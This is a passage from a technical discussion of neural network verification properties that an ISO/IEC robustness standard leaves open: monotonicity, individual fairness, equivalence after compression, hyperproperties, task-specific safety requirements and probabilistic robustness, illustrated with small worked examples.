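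The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which lowers its certified accuracy on photographs. The best unverified methods reach 78.1 percent at the same distance. The proof also takes a few theorems of linear algebra as axioms and treats the network as a function on real numbers, an assumption that Murray later exploited.

### Monotonicity

A network is monotone in input i if raising that input never lowers the output:

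f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x_i ≤ y_i and all other inputs are equal

Surrogate networks often need to be monotonic because the quantity they imitate is known to rise or fall as certain inputs increase. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lists monotonicity in some inputs among the requirements for surrogates, alongside the local stability that Airbus tested on aircraft stresses.

Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives the weights of a toy network for warning pilots that an aircraft may overrun the runway. The network has four hidden layers of three ReLUs each. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, each scaled to between −1 and 1. One output score is the runway length, 2,500, minus an estimated braking distance, and the other is the negative of the first. The network therefore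 advises landing if the estimate is less than 2,500.

A faster aircraft should not need less runway. With the other five inputs at 0, running the network gives:

| Speed | Estimated braking distance |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 94.5 |
| 0.31 | 87.4 |
| 0.35 | 88.6 |
| 1.00 | 896 |

The first two rows are a counterexample to monotonicity. The cause is one unit in the last hidden layer, which has both positive and negative incoming weights and whose output falls as speed rises. Above a speed of 0.41 this unit stays off, and all the remaining weights between speed and the estimate have the signs needed for the estimate to rise with speed. The estimate is therefore monotone from 0.41 to 1. Urban built the network as an illustration, so the failure is not evidence about networks in aircraft.

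Neither stability nor sensitivity detects the fault. The advice is to land in every row of the table, so it meets the stability criterion. Between speeds of 0.30 and 0.35, the estimate varies by about 7.1, so it passes a sensitivity threshold of 10. A monotone estimate that rose by 12 over the same interval would fail. A sensitivity threshold limits the size of a change, whereas monotonicity restricts its direction. The sentiment example in the draft of Part 3 does restrict the direction, but ISO/IEC classify that test as a sensitivity test.

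### Individual fairness

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish group fairness from individual fairness in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. Group fairness compares how often the members of different groups receive each prediction, while individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people. Individual fairness is easier to express as a verification query, because group fairness depends on who is in the population and so is not determined by a region D alone.

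Athavale and colleagues split an input into a sensitive attribute s, such as gender, and the remaining attributes n. A network is globally fair if

class(s, n) = class(s′, n′) whenever s ≠ s′ and ‖n − n′‖ ≤ ε

With continuous attributes and ε above zero, this property fails for the same reason as simple global robustness. If two similar people both have s = 0, each must get the same label as a person with s = 1 who otherwise matches the first of them. The two must therefore share a label, and repeating the argument along a chain of similar people extends that label to everyone.

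Athavale and colleagues solve this problem with their confidence threshold. Their program also searches for the lowest threshold at which a network is fair, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it. An engineer can instead set ε to 0, so only the sensitive attribute s changes. For one person, this is a stability criterion on a domain that contains one input per value of s. It is weaker than stability across the whole population, because different people may get different labels.

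In the example network, let x1 be an exam score and x2 a sensitive attribute equal to 0 or 1. The network predicts class A if x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5.

| Exam scores in the domain | Fair with ε = 0? | Same label for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | Yes, x1 − x2 is at least 1 | Yes |
| 0 to 0.4, or 2 to 3 | Yes | No |
| 0 to 3 | No, at x1 = 1 the attribute decides the label | No |

The second row passes the fairness test but fails a stability criterion. Verification also cannot detect every form of unfairness. A network that ignores the sensitive attribute may still discriminate through another input, such as a postcode, which can reveal a person's ethnicity.

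### Original and compressed networks

Engineers often compress a network before deployment by rounding its weights or removing some of them. Let f be the original and g the compressed network. Two common requirements are

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in D

for scores, and class f(x) = class g(x) for every x in D for labels. The standard's conditions for comparing networks do not express either. Under clause 5.3, engineers can test whether two networks meet the same criterion on the same domain, but both can pass with different answers. For example, if one labels every image in D "car" and the other labels every image "ship", both are stable and they never agree.

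Suppose compression changes one weight of the example network, so that the second hidden unit becomes ReLU(x1 − 0.9·x2). When each input moves by up to 0.2 around (1, 0), all units stay on, and the two versions of score A differ by exactly 0.1·x2. This is at most 0.02 in size, which proves equivalence on this square for any δ of 0.02 or more. Both networks predict class A throughout the square. Outside it, the labels can differ. At (1, 0.52), the original network's scores for A and B are 2.00 and 2.04, so it predicts B, while the compressed network's are 2.05 and 1.99, so it predicts A.

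Proving equivalence on D lets an engineer transfer results from f to g. If the margin of f is above 2δ everywhere and no score differs by more than δ, g gives the same labels as f. Clause 7.4 may address part of this problem.

### Two copies joined into one network

Global robustness, monotonicity and individual fairness all compare two runs of one network, while equivalence compares two networks on one input. Researchers call such statements hyperproperties. An ordinary verifier examines one run at a time, but an engineer can place two copies side by side and treat them as a single network:

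F(x, y) = (f(x), f(y))

When two copies of the network are combined into one graph, the region contains pairs of inputs (x, y), and the acceptable outputs are also pairs. For global robustness, x and y both lie in D and are at most ε apart. For monotonicity, they are equal except that y_i is at least x_i. For equivalence, a different network g replaces the second copy, and the inputs are equal. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) uses this construction to turn a range of global specifications into ordinary queries on the larger graph.

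Joining the two copies of the network is simple, but it doubles the number of ReLUs, which makes verification harder. Doubling the ReLUs squares the maximum number of on-off patterns. For a network with 20 ReLUs, the maximum rises from about a million to about a trillion. Researchers found in 2017 that global robustness was infeasible to verify with the tools of the time.

A verifier also loses precision if it bounds the copies separately. In the compression example, score A lies in [1.6, 2.4] for the original network and [1.58, 2.42] for the compressed one. Subtracting these ranges bounds the difference by 0.82, about 40 times the true maximum of 0.02. Athavale and colleagues give a similar example with two identical copies of a network that computes the same function as score A. On the unit square, subtracting the zonotopes for the two copies bounds the difference by 1, while carrying a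 third zonotope for the difference through the layers gives a bound of exactly 0.

For global robustness, the inputs are close but not equal, so the verifier must represent both facts. TwoSafe does this with one shared noise symbol and one private symbol for each copy. If an input ranges from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e0 + 0.05·e1 and y = 0.5 + 0.45·e0 + 0.05·e2

The shared symbol e0 moves both inputs together, and e1 and e2 let them differ by up to 0.1. These expressions describe exactly the permitted pairs. A tool that splits the input range into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] and checks both copies on the same interval misses the pair 0.49 and 0.51. TwoSafe splits the ranges of the noise symbols instead, so each pair falls into at least one part.

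Roy and colleagues explain that version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB query format lets engineers declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. Engineers can therefore write queries about monotonicity, global robustness and equivalence without first merging the model files.

### Requirements taken from the task

An input-output requirement says that f(x) lies in Y for every x in D, which is the basic form of a verification query. It differs from stability because Y comes from the task and does not depend on the network's answer at some sample.

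The best-known examples concern the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten such properties in 2017 alongside their verifier, Reluplex. One property requires that a network not choose "clear of conflict", the command that calls for no turn, when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks they tested.

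Stability neither implies this property nor follows from it. A network that always outputs "clear of conflict" is stable but violates the property. A network that outputs a weak left turn in part of the region and a strong left turn in the rest satisfies the property, even though it is not stable because its label changes. The two can coincide only if Y contains a single label, in which case a stability criterion that names that label in advance is the same query.

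The match is closer for regression. The interval formula for stability, l ≤ f(x) ≤ u, has the form of a task requirement if the limits come from the task. For example, Urban's toy network must advise landing for every input between −1 and 1, so its estimated braking distance must stay below 2,500. Urban first applies interval arithmetic, which bounds the landing score minus the other score between −6,171 and 5,000. This corresponds to an upper bound of 5,586 on the estimated distance, which is above 2,500, so the result is inconclusive.

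The network nevertheless meets the requirement. Two units of the last hidden layer can contribute to the estimate. The first contributes at most 1,864, at a corner of the input box. The second could contribute a large amount only if one unit in the layer before it were high while another was near zero, which cannot happen because both depend on the same earlier units. This dependence limits the second unit's contribution to 196, so the estimate is at most 2,060. The same network fails monotonicity, so proving this requirement does not prove monotonicity.

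Dolcetti and colleagues classify such requirements as safety, separate from robustness and fairness, so by their classification a standard on robustness need not define them. But clause 5 comes close to defining them, since a stability criterion relies on information about the expected output. An engineer who has that information may find it simpler to state the requirement directly.

### How often a condition fails

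A single counterexample defeats a stability criterion, however rare it is. Probabilistic robustness instead limits the probability of failure. For a distribution μ on D and a permitted probability p, it requires

P(class(x) ≠ class(x0)) ≤ p, with x drawn from μ

In the example network, let each input vary by up to 0.3 around (1, 0), with all points in the resulting square equally likely. The label changes only in a triangle at one corner of the square. The triangle has area 0.005 and the square has area 0.36, so the probability of failure is 1.4 percent. The network passes if the maximum allowed probability p is 2 percent and fails if it is 1 percent. Checking a stability criterion would show only that the label can change.

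Stability implies a failure probability of zero for every distribution over the allowed inputs, but a failure probability of zero under one distribution does not guarantee stability. For example, when the inputs move by up to 0.25, the scores tie at one corner and class A wins everywhere else. Under a uniform distribution, that corner has probability zero, so the failure probability is also zero. The tie still violates a strict stability criterion.

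Clause 5 mentions probabilities only for reachability in stochastic environments, where the randomness comes from the environment and not from the choice of input. The draft of Part 3 fills this gap with "statistical reliability engineering", in which a tester estimates the probability of a violation by sampling and compares it with a critical probability set in advance.

Plain sampling works poorly for rare failures. In the example, a test of 100 random inputs finds no failure about a quarter of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs about three million random inputs without a failure.

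Multi-level splitting, one of the methods in the draft, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The levels in this example are values of the margin:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Margin is at most 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Margin is at most 0.2, given that it is at most 0.6 | 25% |
| Margin is at most 0, given that it is at most 0.2 | 25% |
| All three | 1.4% |

Each step needs only enough samples to estimate a fairly large probability. Drawing the samples for the later steps is difficult because they must come from the part of D where the margin is already low. If the search misses a separate region of failures, the estimate is too low.

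A verifier can prove the property without sampling. It divides the square into 25 equal cells and runs a stability query on each. The queries prove that the label is A throughout 24 cells, so all failures lie in the remaining one. Their probability is therefore at most 4 percent, which proves the property for p = 5 percent. This bound is nearly three times the true value. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

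Probabilistic robustness depends on the input distribution μ as well as the network. If measurement errors cluster around zero, inputs in the corner triangle become less likely. If an attacker chooses the input, the probability is irrelevant because the attacker will pick a point in the triangle. An engineer who reports probabilistic robustness should therefore state μ as well as D and p, and should not present the result as evidence of protection against attack.

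### Defects, or room left on purpose

ISO/IEC probably left the list open deliberately, since it added a caveat after the 2022 draft that the list is not exhaustive. It also had reason to wait. The confidence-based definition and its first verifier date from 2024, the year after the standard was published, and the symmetric form dates from 2026. A formula fixed in 2023 might have required something that no tool could check on a network of useful size. Fairness and task-specific safety are separate subjects from robustness, so leaving them out keeps the standard within the scope of its title.

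This defence does not work for global robustness. Clause 5.1 already uses the term, and every useful classifier violates the obvious formula on an ordinary domain. Leino and colleagues had described both the problem and a repair in 2021. An engineer who writes the obvious formula will get a counterexample and may blame the network. Two suppliers could also claim global robustness using different repairs, one with a network that often abstains and the other with a network whose confidence rarely exceeds the threshold. A note stating that the property needs an abstain class, a confidence threshold or a tolerance would prevent both problems without favouring any method.

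The omission of monotonicity is more debatable. Monotonicity concerns how the output should respond to informative changes, which ISO/IEC also discuss in the note on sensitivity, where the wording is reversed. Adding a one-sided criterion would give the note a definite criterion to refer to. The case for adding equivalence depends on clause 7.4. The case for adding probabilistic robustness to Part 2 is weak because it fits more naturally in Part 3.

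Clause 5 specifies what a stability or sensitivity criterion must contain, but the standard gives no such rules for properties that an engineer adds to its open list. For the properties above, the criteria would need to specify the relation between the two inputs, the threshold below which the network may abstain or disagree, and the distribution of inputs.
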